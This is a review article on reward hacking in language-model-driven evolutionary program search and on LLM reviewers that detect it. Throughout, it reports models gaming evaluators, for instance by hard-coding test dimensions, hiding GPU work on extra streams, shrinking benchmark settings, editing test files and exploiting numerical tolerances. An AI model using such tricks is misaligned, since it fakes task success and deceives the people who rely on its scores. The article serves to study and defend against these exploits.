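# Using language models to check evolved programs for evaluator exploits

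## How language models evolve programs, and how programs exploit the evaluator

In evolutionary program search, a large language model rewrites existing programs to try to improve them. Code called the evaluator automatically runs and scores each new version, and the model rewrites the best-scoring versions in the next round. Researchers have used the method since 2023 to find new mathematical constructions, and more recently to design circuits for computer chips.

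The evaluator is the weak point because programs survive by scoring well, and a program can score well in ways unrelated to the task. One remedy is to have another language model read the programs and look for such exploits. How much this can help depends a good deal on how the search works.

### The search loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. One test case was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 such that no three of them sum to zero modulo 3. A person supplies an evaluator and a skeleton program. The evaluator checks a proposed set and returns its size. The skeleton builds a set greedily, repeatedly adding the highest-priority vector that does not break the rule. FunSearch evolves only the small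 function that assigns the priorities, which initially returns a constant.

Every program that runs correctly goes into a database along with its scores. The database consists of several islands, which are separate populations that evolve side by side. To begin a round, FunSearch picks an island at random and draws two programs from it. This is parent selection, and it leans heavily towards high scores. Programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster, and the chance of choosing cluster i is

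P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T),

where sᵢ is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the island fills up and then periodically jumps back. A cluster that leads another by five times T is about 148 times as likely to supply a parent. Within the chosen cluster, shorter programs have the better odds.

The prompt then shows the language model the two parents, labelled version 0 and version 1 in ascending order of score, followed by the empty header of a version 2 for it to complete. Later systems put more into the prompt. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the AlphaEvolve pattern, in which the prompt contains a task description, earlier programs with their scores and the parent to improve, and the model answers with search-and-replace edits to the parent's code.

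The evaluator then runs the new program, called the candidate, on a set of inputs and combines the results into one score, for instance by averaging. FunSearch throws away candidates that exceed the time or memory limit or produce invalid output. It adds the rest to the island their parents came from, and the loop starts again.

These systems keep programs on separate islands because a single population tends to get stuck, with every program a near-copy of one mediocre success. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a copy of the top program on a surviving island. In *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine ranking algorithms, a fixed share of the top programs on each island instead migrates periodically to neighbouring islands. RankEvolve also uses a technique called MAP-Elites, which sorts each island's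 programs into a grid by code length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. The grid preserves some unusual programs, but a new program replaces the one in an occupied cell only if it scores strictly higher.

FunSearch's loop doesn't require anyone to read the programs it generates. Its results took on the order of a million samples from the language model, typically with 15 processes generating programs and 150 evaluating them. Even so, only four of 140 runs found the record cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions.

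### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that Google DeepMind built as the successor to FunSearch. The agent applies FunSearch's loop to much larger pieces of software. The following rows come from a comparison of the two systems reprinted in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025).

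| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Language model samples | millions | thousands |
| Context in the prompt | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Objective | one metric | several metrics at once |

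Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company regularly uses the system in designing its next generation of AI chips, and that it cut redundant writing in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Google also offers AlphaEvolve commercially, and according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers provide working code and specify the metrics to improve. Many evaluators therefore now come from people who have never run such a search before.

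The increase in program size matters most for checking, because an exploit is harder to spot in a file of several hundred lines, which may open its own processes and manage its own memory, than in a twenty-line priority function. More recent designs replace the single rewriting step with an agent. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), each island has its own language model, which can write and run analysis scripts before it submits a candidate, but the evaluator scores only the candidate file.

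### Four kinds of exploit

An exploit is a way of scoring well without doing the task the evaluator was meant to measure. Many papers call this reward hacking. The best-documented examples come from kernels, the low-level programs that run one computation on a graphics processor, because their evaluators score speed and speed is easy to fake. Many of these studies use KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a model must write a faster replacement for code in the standard PyTorch library. Some of the examples below come from outside evolutionary search, but an evolutionary search whose evaluator had the same flaw would reward the same code.

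The simplest exploit is an answer that works only on the test inputs. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the KernelBench problems to seven language models, took five independent attempts at each and kept the fastest correct one, without using evolution. One problem asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had exactly the test's dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returned it untouched. The evaluator recorded a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by −1, the kernel failed completely.

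The model could write such a precise check because the KernelBench prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs. For inputs of any other size, the kernel contained a genuine ReLU routine, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of deliberate cheating. They may be right, but intent matters little here because a search that keeps whatever scores well would keep this kernel however it came about.

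Programs can also exploit the way an evaluator measures time. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write fast KernelBench kernels using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to raise its scores. A graphics processor can work through several queues of jobs, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main stream. In the initial round of training, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) created extra streams and did their work there, so the clock stopped before the work was finished. This produced an apparent 18-fold speedup overall, with no real gain in performance. Making the timer wait for every stream fixed the problem. GitHub users later found a different timing trick in the system's code, which returned a placeholder object instead of a computed matrix product. The multiplication took place only when the correctness check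 read the values, after the clock had stopped.

CUDA-L1 is closer to evolutionary search than its training method suggests. It keeps a database of scored programs, favours the better ones and includes two of them in each prompt. Unlike a search with a fixed model, it also trains the model as it runs, which may make a successful trick spread faster than it would through prompts alone.

Some of the code generated in the same project tampered with the test. Each KernelBench problem fixes settings such as the batch size (how many examples the program processes at once) and the dimensions of the data. The code reduced these values, so the timer measured a smaller job than the one in the problem. Li and colleagues responded in part by adding a line to the prompt telling the model to leave the settings alone. A program can also tamper more directly, by altering the evaluation code itself. *RealisticTritonBench*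 (2026), a benchmark that tests kernels inside working AI software, lists this as environment manipulation and guards against it by running the timer and the accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel cannot reach.

A program can also exploit a flaw in the metric without tampering with the evaluator. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design better probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, in this case to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They also used it to improve the prompt that generated disguised attacks for testing the probes, and the exploit appeared in this second task. The metric counted a missing response as a success for the attacker, and in early runs AlphaEvolve sometimes drifted towards extremely long attacks that crashed the server, which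 raised the score. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem by changing the metric to count a missing response as a failure. They describe such surprises as common.

The probe-design task had a different problem. AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 designs, and Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came partly from luck, because some random starting points happen to suit the chosen metric. The evolved probes beat the original on the test data, but by a smaller margin than during the search. This is not quite an exploit, because the code does what it appears to do and contains no trick for a reader to find.

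### Leaky numerical checks

Mathematics might look safer, since a construction either satisfies the conditions or does not. In practice the evaluator often checks an approximation. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and report what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. One source was the replacement of a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, by a check at a finite number of points. (They also mention unreliable answers from cheap language models.)

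Their first attempt at any problem shows how this goes. The problem asks for the smallest constant C such that every integrable function f satisfies

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x+t) dx ≤ C · (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Earlier work had placed C between 0.37 and 0.411. Raising the lower bound means finding a function that makes the left side large relative to the squared integral on the right. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and computed the integrals numerically. A numerical integrator samples a function at finitely many points, so if the function varies wildly between them, the computed integral can be far from the true one. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function of this sort, with a score that no function could actually achieve.

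They write that if they tried again, they would restrict the search to bounded step functions with steps of fixed size. The integrals of these functions reduce to finite sums, so there is nothing to exploit between the sample points. They would also use what they call search mode, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a good construction within a time limit instead of writing one down directly.

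Tao gives a related case in the blog post *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from four other vertices, and the first version of the evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. A degenerate polygon whose vertices nearly coincide can pass such a check without being close to a solution.

### Why the score does not help, and the source code might

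In the database, an exploit and a real improvement look alike because each is a program with a high score. The score can't be used to tell them apart, since it comes from the measurement that the exploit has corrupted. The integral problem was an exception because a theorem had already ruled out any value above 0.411, but most tasks have no such proven limit.

A sudden jump in the score is a reason to suspect an exploit, but it is weak evidence of one. One CUDA-L1 kernel legitimately ran 64 times faster than the original. The task was to multiply a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and the kernel scaled each row instead of doing the full multiplication. That gain is far bigger than the fake 18-fold speedup from hidden streams. Checking for sudden jumps would also miss an exploit that gained only 10%.

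Selection can then make one undetected exploit the ancestor of much of the population. FunSearch's formula chooses a program with an inflated score as a parent far more often than its neighbours with accurate scores, and later prompts include its code as the example to improve on. If the program is the best on its island at the four-hourly reset, FunSearch may also copy it to other islands.

Held-out tests, which use checks or data that the search never uses for scoring, catch some of these exploits. The negated inputs exposed the ReLU kernel immediately, and Kramár and colleagues advise tracking extra metrics that the search does not optimise. But someone has to think of the right test in advance, so held-out tests can miss inventive exploits that nobody anticipated.

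The remaining option is to read the program. Evolutionary search produces source code, so a reader can spot several of the exploits above without running anything, such as a comparison with the exact dimensions of the test, the creation of a second stream, or a line that lowers the batch size. FunSearch showed that evolved code can be legible enough to learn from. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one evolved function and noticed that it treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three. They restricted the search to constructions with that symmetry and so raised the known lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

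People cannot read thousands of candidates, so there is a case for having a language model do it. We call such a model a reviewer. Li and colleagues added a reviewer to their training, and Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers read the winning kernels. A flag is a reviewer's verdict that a candidate contains an exploit. A miss is an exploit that the reviewer passes as legitimate, and a false alarm is a legitimate program that the reviewer flags.

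Not all evolved code is as clear as the FunSearch example. Georgiev and colleagues found the programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode hard to interpret. Late in the probe-design run, Kramár and colleagues saw the best programs fill up with comments about things like "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts had asked for crazy ideas. Some exploits also can't be recognized from the candidate alone. The irregular function that beat the integral problem looks like cheating only to a reader who knows how the evaluator computes its integrals.

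## What the reviewer reads and what counts as an exploit

Existing systems differ in what they give the reviewer to read and in how they define cheating. Some provide only the candidate program's source code. Others also provide the evaluator, an expert's solution or a log of everything the model did while writing the program.

### What each input reveals

A reviewer can detect an exploit from source code alone if it sits entirely inside the program, such as a comparison with the test's exact dimensions, but can't tell from the code what happened to other files. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents nine programming problems with faulty tests and used two detectors. GPT-4o read the final code, and a separate audit recorded any edits to the test files. Without any intervention, 85 of 360 runs contained an exploit. In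 50 of them the agent hard-coded answers. In the other 35 it tampered with the test files, which a reviewer could not detect from the final code alone.

The reviewer reads the task description to learn what the program should compute, and the evaluator code to find where a check falls short of the task. A kernel that returns its input unchanged is obviously wrong for ReLU, but the reviewer needs to read the input generator to see why it passed.

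Evaluator code is especially important in numerical work. A standard test problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. According to *ThetaEvolve*, OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve) tolerates errors of up to 10⁻⁶ in a packing, a similar system called ShinkaEvolve tolerates 10⁻⁷, and AlphaEvolve tolerates no overlap at all. A program printed in *SeaEvo* (2026) for a related packing problem adds 10⁻⁹ to the squared distance between two centres before taking the square root. Programmers often do this to keep an optimiser stable, but it also makes the circles seem slightly farther apart than they are. For centres 0.2 apart, the error is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. An evaluator with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept an overlap of that size and one with zero tolerance would reject it, so a reviewer can't tell from the candidate alone whether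 the line affects the score.

A reference solution shows how much work a legitimate program has to do, which makes missing steps easier to notice. The reviewer uses the measured score to see how large an improvement the code has to account for. For instance, CUDA-L1's legitimate 64-fold speedup could be explained from the source code.

The edits made to the parent program show deletions, which are not visible in the finished file. But a reviewer who reads only the edits can miss an exploit inherited from the parent, because the edits themselves may be harmless.

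The last input is the writing model's own account of what it did. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) trained a small classifier on transcripts from three coding agents. Given only the agents' actions, the classifier had an AUC of 0.76, meaning it ranked a random exploit above a random legitimate run 76% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Most of the useful signal was in the agents' reasoning, but that signal is fragile, since paraphrasing the reasoning produced a 23% evasion rate.

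A search like FunSearch only asks the model to complete a function, so it produces no explanation for a reviewer to read. Newer systems do produce one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, an evolutionary system in which each coding agent records what it tried and why the score improved. A reviewer could check that explanation against the code, but it would be unwise to take it on trust.

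### One prompt or a reviewing agent

The simplest reviewer gets a single prompt, so its designer has to decide in advance what it will see. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives a typical layout from reinforcement learning. The prompt contains a general account of reward hacking, a description of how the evaluator behaves, a list of ways to manipulate it, a scale from 0 to 10, and the task with the model's response. The description deliberately leaves out the specific loophole, so the reviewer has to find it. Reviewers use different parts of the scale, so each combination of reviewer and environment has its own threshold for a flag.

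*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, gives its two reviewers much more material. They receive logs of what the agent read and wrote, its calls to the evaluator, the final program, the agent's written results and recomputed scores. They first decide whether the improvement came from an exploit and then classify the mechanism.

A reviewing agent can instead open files itself. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), which tests coding agents, gives the reviewer access to the task directory and instructs it to read the files before deciding. The reviewer looks for changes to the tests, direct writes to the file that holds the score, and copying from the solution folder. It can also answer that there is too little evidence.

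Vesper uses this kind of agent in an evolutionary search, where a separate session inspects each candidate's code after scoring. The agent can follow a suspicious import into another file, but it uses more compute per candidate than a single prompt.

### A list of known exploits

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for graphics processors. The model receives a PyTorch program and has to produce a Triton version with the same output. An incorrect kernel earns 0. A correct one earns

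σ(1 + s − 1.8), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and s is its speed relative to PyTorch's own compiler. This formula makes it worthwhile to write no real kernel at all. A program that hands the job back to PyTorch and matches the compiler's speed has s = 1 and earns about 0.55, while an honest attempt with a bug earns nothing.

Tehrani and colleagues found six versions of this trick:

- calling the standard PyTorch operator directly
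- calling it and then passing the result through a kernel that merely copies it
- using kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones
- running a real kernel and discarding its output
- putting the kernel in a branch that never executes
- defining a kernel and never calling it

First, a static check follows every name in the code, starting from the program's main class, and the program earns 0 if the check doesn't reach a kernel. This catches a kernel that is never called, but misses one in a dead branch, because its name still appears in the code, and one that adds zeros, because it does run.

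GPT-5 then reviews the programs that get through. Its prompt lists six known categories of exploit, and it can also label an exploit as an unknown category. It needs this extra label because all six categories cover programs that avoid writing a useful kernel. Doing the work on a hidden stream or shrinking the batch size fits none of them, so GPT-5 has to rely on its own judgment of what counts as cheating in those cases.

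A separate tool can send the writing model the reason for a flag and advice on avoiding the problem. This helps the model repair its code, but may also teach it what the reviewer flags. Tehrani and colleagues do not report the reviewer's miss rate or false alarm rate.

### A rubric and an expert's solution

HackDetector gives its reviewer an example of good work to compare against. The tool checks entries to GSO, a benchmark in which coding agents try to speed up real software. The project page, GSO (2025), lists more than 100 tasks from ten codebases. To succeed, an entry must pass the correctness tests and reach at least 95% of a human expert's speedup.

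In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) assemble a case file containing the relevant tests, the expert's patch (a set of edits to the code), the model's patch and a short rubric defining what counts as an improvement and what counts as gaming the benchmark. GPT-5 judges the file K times independently, giving reasons each time, and the majority vote determines the verdict. The confidence is the majority's share of the votes, so a 4–1 split gives 80%.

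That figure measures only how consistent GPT-5 is, so if GPT-5 makes the same mistake every time, the confidence is still 100%. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of its flags by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not exploits the system never flagged.

On average, HackDetector flagged 30% of attempts as exploits, and 18% of attempts were flagged exploits that had passed the correctness tests. For OpenAI's o3, that second share reached 30%. Most of these exploits failed the speed requirement, leaving 1–5%. These figures come from coding agents making individual attempts, not from an evolutionary search.

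The expert's patch is particularly useful when an exploit looks like ordinary optimisation. One task was to speed up row selection in Hugging Face's Datasets library, which can fetch consecutive rows about 100 times faster than scattered ones. The expert's code compared every row number in the list with a counter, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's version checked only the first, middle and last. If asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, Claude's version treats the list as consecutive because 0, 2 and 4 are in the right places, and it returns row 3 instead of row 7, but no test contained such a list.

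Other cases depend on what the edits do. A Gemini model sped up the Pydantic library by deleting the code that registers new classes, so Python could no longer save objects of those classes. o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at start-up, and this file replaced the copy of NumPy under test with a different one. A reviewer has to know which copy the benchmark should measure to see the problem.

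### When a stored answer is a solution

Hard-coded answers appear on most lists of exploits, but for some tasks a hard-coded answer is a complete solution. Take the 26 circles again. Circle i has centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ. A packing is valid if every circle lies inside the square and every pair satisfies

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

A program could print 78 stored numbers, three for each circle, and still complete the task, which is to produce a packing. The evaluator checks each circle against the walls, checks all 325 pairs for overlap and adds up the radii. There is no other input on which the program might fail. Packomania, a database of the best-known packings, accepted ten new records, for between 101 and 114 circles, from the search in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026).

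Now suppose the task is to write a program that packs any number of circles, and the evaluator tests every number from 10 to 30. A program that stores 21 lists, one for each number, could get a top score but would have nothing to print for 31 circles. Although every stored packing is valid, the program doesn't contain the general method that the task requires.

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on both kinds of task. In search mode, only the final construction matters, and each new program searches for an improvement on the best construction so far, so reusing stored coordinates is part of the design. In what they call generalizer mode, the program has to work for any n, and the evaluator tests it on a range of values. They used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) over finite number systems of prime size. One result was a three-dimensional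 construction that, unlike any finite table, works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

Some tables are harder to judge. In a GSO task to speed up NumPy's exponential function, GPT-5 wrote a patch that stores an answer for each of the 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs and leaves everything else to the original function. Shetty and Jain still count it as an exploit, because it speeds up only the case that some tests use and replaces a standard NumPy operation with a wrapper that lacks some of its normal behaviour. The expert improved the built-in operation itself. The ruling seems reasonable, but it depends on what NumPy's users need, and a reviewer that flagged every stored table would have reached the same verdict without considering that.

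What counts as an exploit also depends on the purpose of the search. *EvoDuet* (2026) presents a system that evolves web searches alongside programs, and some of its queries were for the exact coordinates of the record 26-circle packing. Copied coordinates still make a valid packing, which may be all that an engineer wants. But if the aim is to find out whether the system can discover packings, copying them is an exploit. The reviewer's instructions in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* apply the stricter standard to coding benchmarks, counting it as an exploit to fetch a published answer but not to try and fail.

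Ishibashi and colleagues name hard-coded outputs as a typical exploit, yet they test Vesper on the 26-circle packing problem, where fixed coordinates would be a fair answer. They do not publish the instructions for Vesper's reviewer, so some of the packings it flags could be legitimate.

### Nine reviewers and an unsettled rule

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) measured how often reviewers disagree. Their benchmark gives a compiled program and its documentation to a coding agent, which must write new source code that behaves the same way. In one experiment, they gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. Three instances each of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the full command history of each run, looking for agents that had obtained the original source code or submitted a wrapper around the original program. A run was flagged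 if at least five of the nine reviewers voted to flag it.

The panel flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. The reviewers disagreed on 16% to 57% of tasks, depending on the model, and disagreed most over Claude Opus 4.6. Their agreement across all 786 tasks, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

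Some of this disagreement could be noise. Nine reviewers who each erred independently on 5% of tasks would disagree on 37% of them, if one dissenting vote counts as disagreement. But Yang and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to whether an agent may read the source code of a project's dependencies, the outside libraries that the project uses.

On a task to rebuild a Rust program called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code of several libraries in a local cache. Five reviewers flagged the run and four passed it. The published reasons from both sides describe the same action, so the reviewers disagreed only about whether it was allowed. On another task, codesnap, the agent fetched public online documentation for the project's own package. Four reviewers flagged this and five did not. A single changed vote would have reversed either result.

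The task rules that Yang and colleagues publish forbid an agent to download the project itself and read its cached source, but they don't mention the project's dependencies, so it is unclear whether the handlr case counts as an exploit. The rules also name the program and its bundled documentation as the only source of truth, which suggests that the codesnap agent broke them, if the same wording applied in that experiment. Adding reviewers would average out random errors, but it could not settle a case that the rules don't cover. Yang and colleagues eventually blocked all internet access.

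Gomez dealt with the ambiguity by setting a definition before the analysis. Hard-coding an answer or editing a test file counts as an exploit, even if the submitted solution is correct. The rule is clear, but the tests in that study were faulty, and an agent that repaired one would count as cheating. Excluding test edits from the definition would lower the baseline exploit rate from 23.6% to 13.9%.

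A reported error rate can therefore combine two problems. The reviewer may miss what a program does, or it may detect this but apply a different rule from the person who labelled the example. *EvilGenie* (2025), the benchmark that supplied Gomez's problems, found its reviewer highly effective in unambiguous cases, which suggests that the second problem accounts for a good part of the apparent error. The exact share is unknown because Yang and colleagues do not count how many of their splits were about the rule. Researchers could estimate it by having each reviewer state what the program does before ruling on whether it is allowed.

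## Reviewing each candidate before it can become a parent

A reviewer protects a search best if it checks each program before the search builds on it. In Vesper, a system from Ishibashi and colleagues, the evaluator scores each candidate, a reviewer then reads it, and a flagged candidate can't become a parent. The researchers also ran the same search without the reviewer. The reviewed runs accepted no impossible scores, but they found no better solutions than the unreviewed runs.

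### How Vesper handles a candidate

Vesper evolves a whole code repository. It starts from a single branch, a saved version of the repository that contains a first algorithm and the evaluation code. In each round, Vesper picks a parent branch and makes a separate working copy of it. A coding agent then has up to an hour to read and edit the files, run tests and fix its own bugs. Up to four agents work at once. In some runs, they can also search a database of earlier agents' code changes, scores and explanations.

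When the agent finishes, the evaluator scores the result, and a second coding agent then reviews the code in its own session.

A single wrong verdict could matter a great deal because each of the five islands holds at most five programs. Vesper draws a parent from the top 20% by score with probability 0.7 and from the rest with probability 0.3. On a full island the top 20% is one program, so an exploit with the highest score there would be the parent about 70% of the time.

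A search does not have to bar flagged programs completely. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to do machine-learning engineering, gives flagged code a reward of −0.5. Its search improves or combines only programs with a positive reward, but a separate debugging step draws on the others. A flagged program that stayed in the database could therefore be selected for repair.

Ishibashi and colleagues go too far when they write that no existing framework had a mechanism for detecting exploits. A year earlier, Novikov and colleagues described an option in AlphaEvolve that uses separate language model calls to grade properties that are hard to write into an evaluator, such as a program's simplicity. AlphaEvolve can add the grade to the scores that guide the search, or discard any program that fails the criterion. A user who made "does not exploit the evaluator" the criterion would have something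 close to Vesper's reviewer. Li and colleagues also used a reviewer in 2025 while training CUDA-L1 to write kernels.

Still, Novikov and colleagues give no example of anyone using the option against exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, mentions programs that exploited the evaluator, getting a high score by returning an unexpected type of value. The study addressed this and other difficulties with an interface that lets people monitor their runs. Vesper may well be the first general program-evolution system that makes exploit review a standard step and reports how many candidates it flagged.

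### The circle-packing experiment

The task was the 26-circle packing problem, in which the score is the sum of the radii. Each run ended after 40 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Either gpt-5.2-codex or the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini wrote the programs, and gpt-5.1-codex-mini reviewed them in every run. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each condition twice. The counts below are averages, and the score is the better of the two.

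| Writing model | Access to past trials | Reviewer | Candidates | Flagged | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | yes | 568 | 92 (16.6%) | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | yes | 338 | 26 (7.8%) | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0 | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
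| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | yes | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

When gpt-5.2-codex ran without review, its highest score was above 10¹⁰, both with and without access to past trials. No packing could achieve such a score, so Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 after the runs were over and reported the best of the rest.

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that review improved the results for gpt-5.2-codex. Without access to past trials, the reviewed and unreviewed runs tied at 2.63599, and with access, the unreviewed runs did better. The smaller model scored higher without review in both conditions.

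The reviewer flagged nothing that the smaller model wrote, so it can't have changed which programs became parents. It could only use up tokens, and Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to this. But with access to past trials, review reduced the number of candidates only from 90 to 87, while the best score fell by 0.024. Having three fewer candidates is unlikely to explain that drop. It is probably due to chance variation between runs, so the lower scores don't show that review does harm. The largest gap for gpt-5.2-codex was 0.005, about a fifth of the size.

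More surprisingly, exploits scoring over 10¹⁰ did little damage to the unreviewed runs. The runs may have found good packings before any exploit appeared, since gpt-5.2-codex reached AlphaEvolve's level after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget. Or the agents may have recognised an exploit in the parent's code and removed it. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report when the first exploit appeared or how many descendants it had.

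Keeping exploits out of parent selection may also add little on circle packing, because parent selection itself may add little there. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling, in which the model writes every program from the task description alone and no program has a parent. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat sampling on circle packing by only 1% to 4%. These runs used another model, gpt-5-mini, and no coding agents, so evolution's lead could be larger in Vesper. A fairer test of review would use a task on which evolution has a clear lead, such as the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Evolution beat sampling on that problem by 23% to 28% in the same study.

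### What a limit on the score can and can't catch

The cutoff at 3 is safe because simple geometry rules out any higher score. The circles don't overlap and all lie inside a square of area 1, so their areas add up to at most 1:

π(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. Therefore

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆)² ≤ 26(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 26/π,

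and the sum of the radii is at most √(26/π) ≈ 2.877.

Reaching that limit would take 26 equal circles that fill the square without gaps, which is impossible. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) lowers it to about 2.717. The proof divides the square into polygons with one circle in each. A circle always leaves part of its polygon uncovered, and it leaves more uncovered if the polygon has few sides. Because the polygons fit together in a plane, their total number of sides is limited, so the total uncovered area can't fall below a certain amount.

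Agarwal also uses exact arithmetic to confirm a packing that scores 2.635983. A score above 2.717 must therefore be false, while one between 2.636 and 2.717 could be a new record or an exploit.

An evaluator could enforce such a limit with one line of code and no extra tokens. Ishibashi and colleagues applied their cutoff only after the unreviewed runs had finished, so the false scores could still influence parent selection. They didn't test a search that rejected impossible scores as they arrived. That comparison is the most needed here because it would show how much the reviewer adds to this simple check.

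Many exploits would stay under the limit, and the reviewer could catch some of them. If an evaluator's overlap test had a bug, a program could submit overlapping circles with a believable total of 2.65. A copied record packing would also stay under the limit, even in a search where copying counts as an exploit.

Programs can also gain a little from numerical tolerance, which probably explains Vesper's own best score of 2.63599. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* gave the record as 2.635983084918 in August 2026, three months after the Vesper paper. That rounds to 2.63598, so a true score of 2.63599 would have been a new record, but Ishibashi and colleagues don't claim one. They don't state their evaluator's tolerance. If it allows overlaps of up to 10⁻⁶, as OpenEvolve's does, a program can enlarge every radius by half that amount and add 26 × 0.0000005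 = 0.000013 to its score. Vesper's score needs a gain of only about 0.000002 over the record.

Other searches show the same effect. *ThetaEvolve* reports 2.6359857 with OpenEvolve's tolerance and 2.63598308 after shrinking the circles slightly to meet exact rules. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used OpenEvolve's checker for its main run and found that subtracting 10⁻⁸ from each radius made the packing exact. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but Vesper's reviewed runs also reached 2.63599. If the tolerance explains this score, the reviewer accepted programs that relied on it. That may have been the right decision, since the code could be an ordinary optimiser working within the evaluator's rules.

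In other tasks, an exploit can produce a plausible score. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for choosing which stored tokens a language model should drop to save memory. Two of four early runs scored 95.6, the same as the model with nothing dropped, because their evolved rules kept every token. A score ceiling of 95.6 would have accepted these programs. The fix was to check that each rule kept exactly the permitted number of tokens. A later program removed the same limit by rewriting a function that comments in the starting code had marked as off limits, a restriction OpenEvolve didn't enforce.

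### What the flags count

The 16.6% and 7.8% that Ishibashi and colleagues present as exploit rates are the shares of candidates that the reviewer flagged. Nobody labelled the candidates independently, so some of the 92 flagged programs could be legitimate, and some that passed could be exploits with believable scores. The number of each kind of error is unknown, and readers can't check the verdicts without published examples of flagged programs.

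The reviewed gpt-5.2-codex runs produced about 1,800 candidates, and none with an impossible score got past the reviewer. If these runs contained exploits like those in the unreviewed runs, the reviewer caught all of them, although a limit on the score would have caught them too.

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer flagged 29 of 352 candidates (8.2%), but their table lists averages of 26 flags and 338 candidates for the only condition that fits. The figures can both be correct if 29 of 352 describes one of the two runs. The other run would then have had about 324 candidates and 23 or 24 flags, a rate of about 7%.

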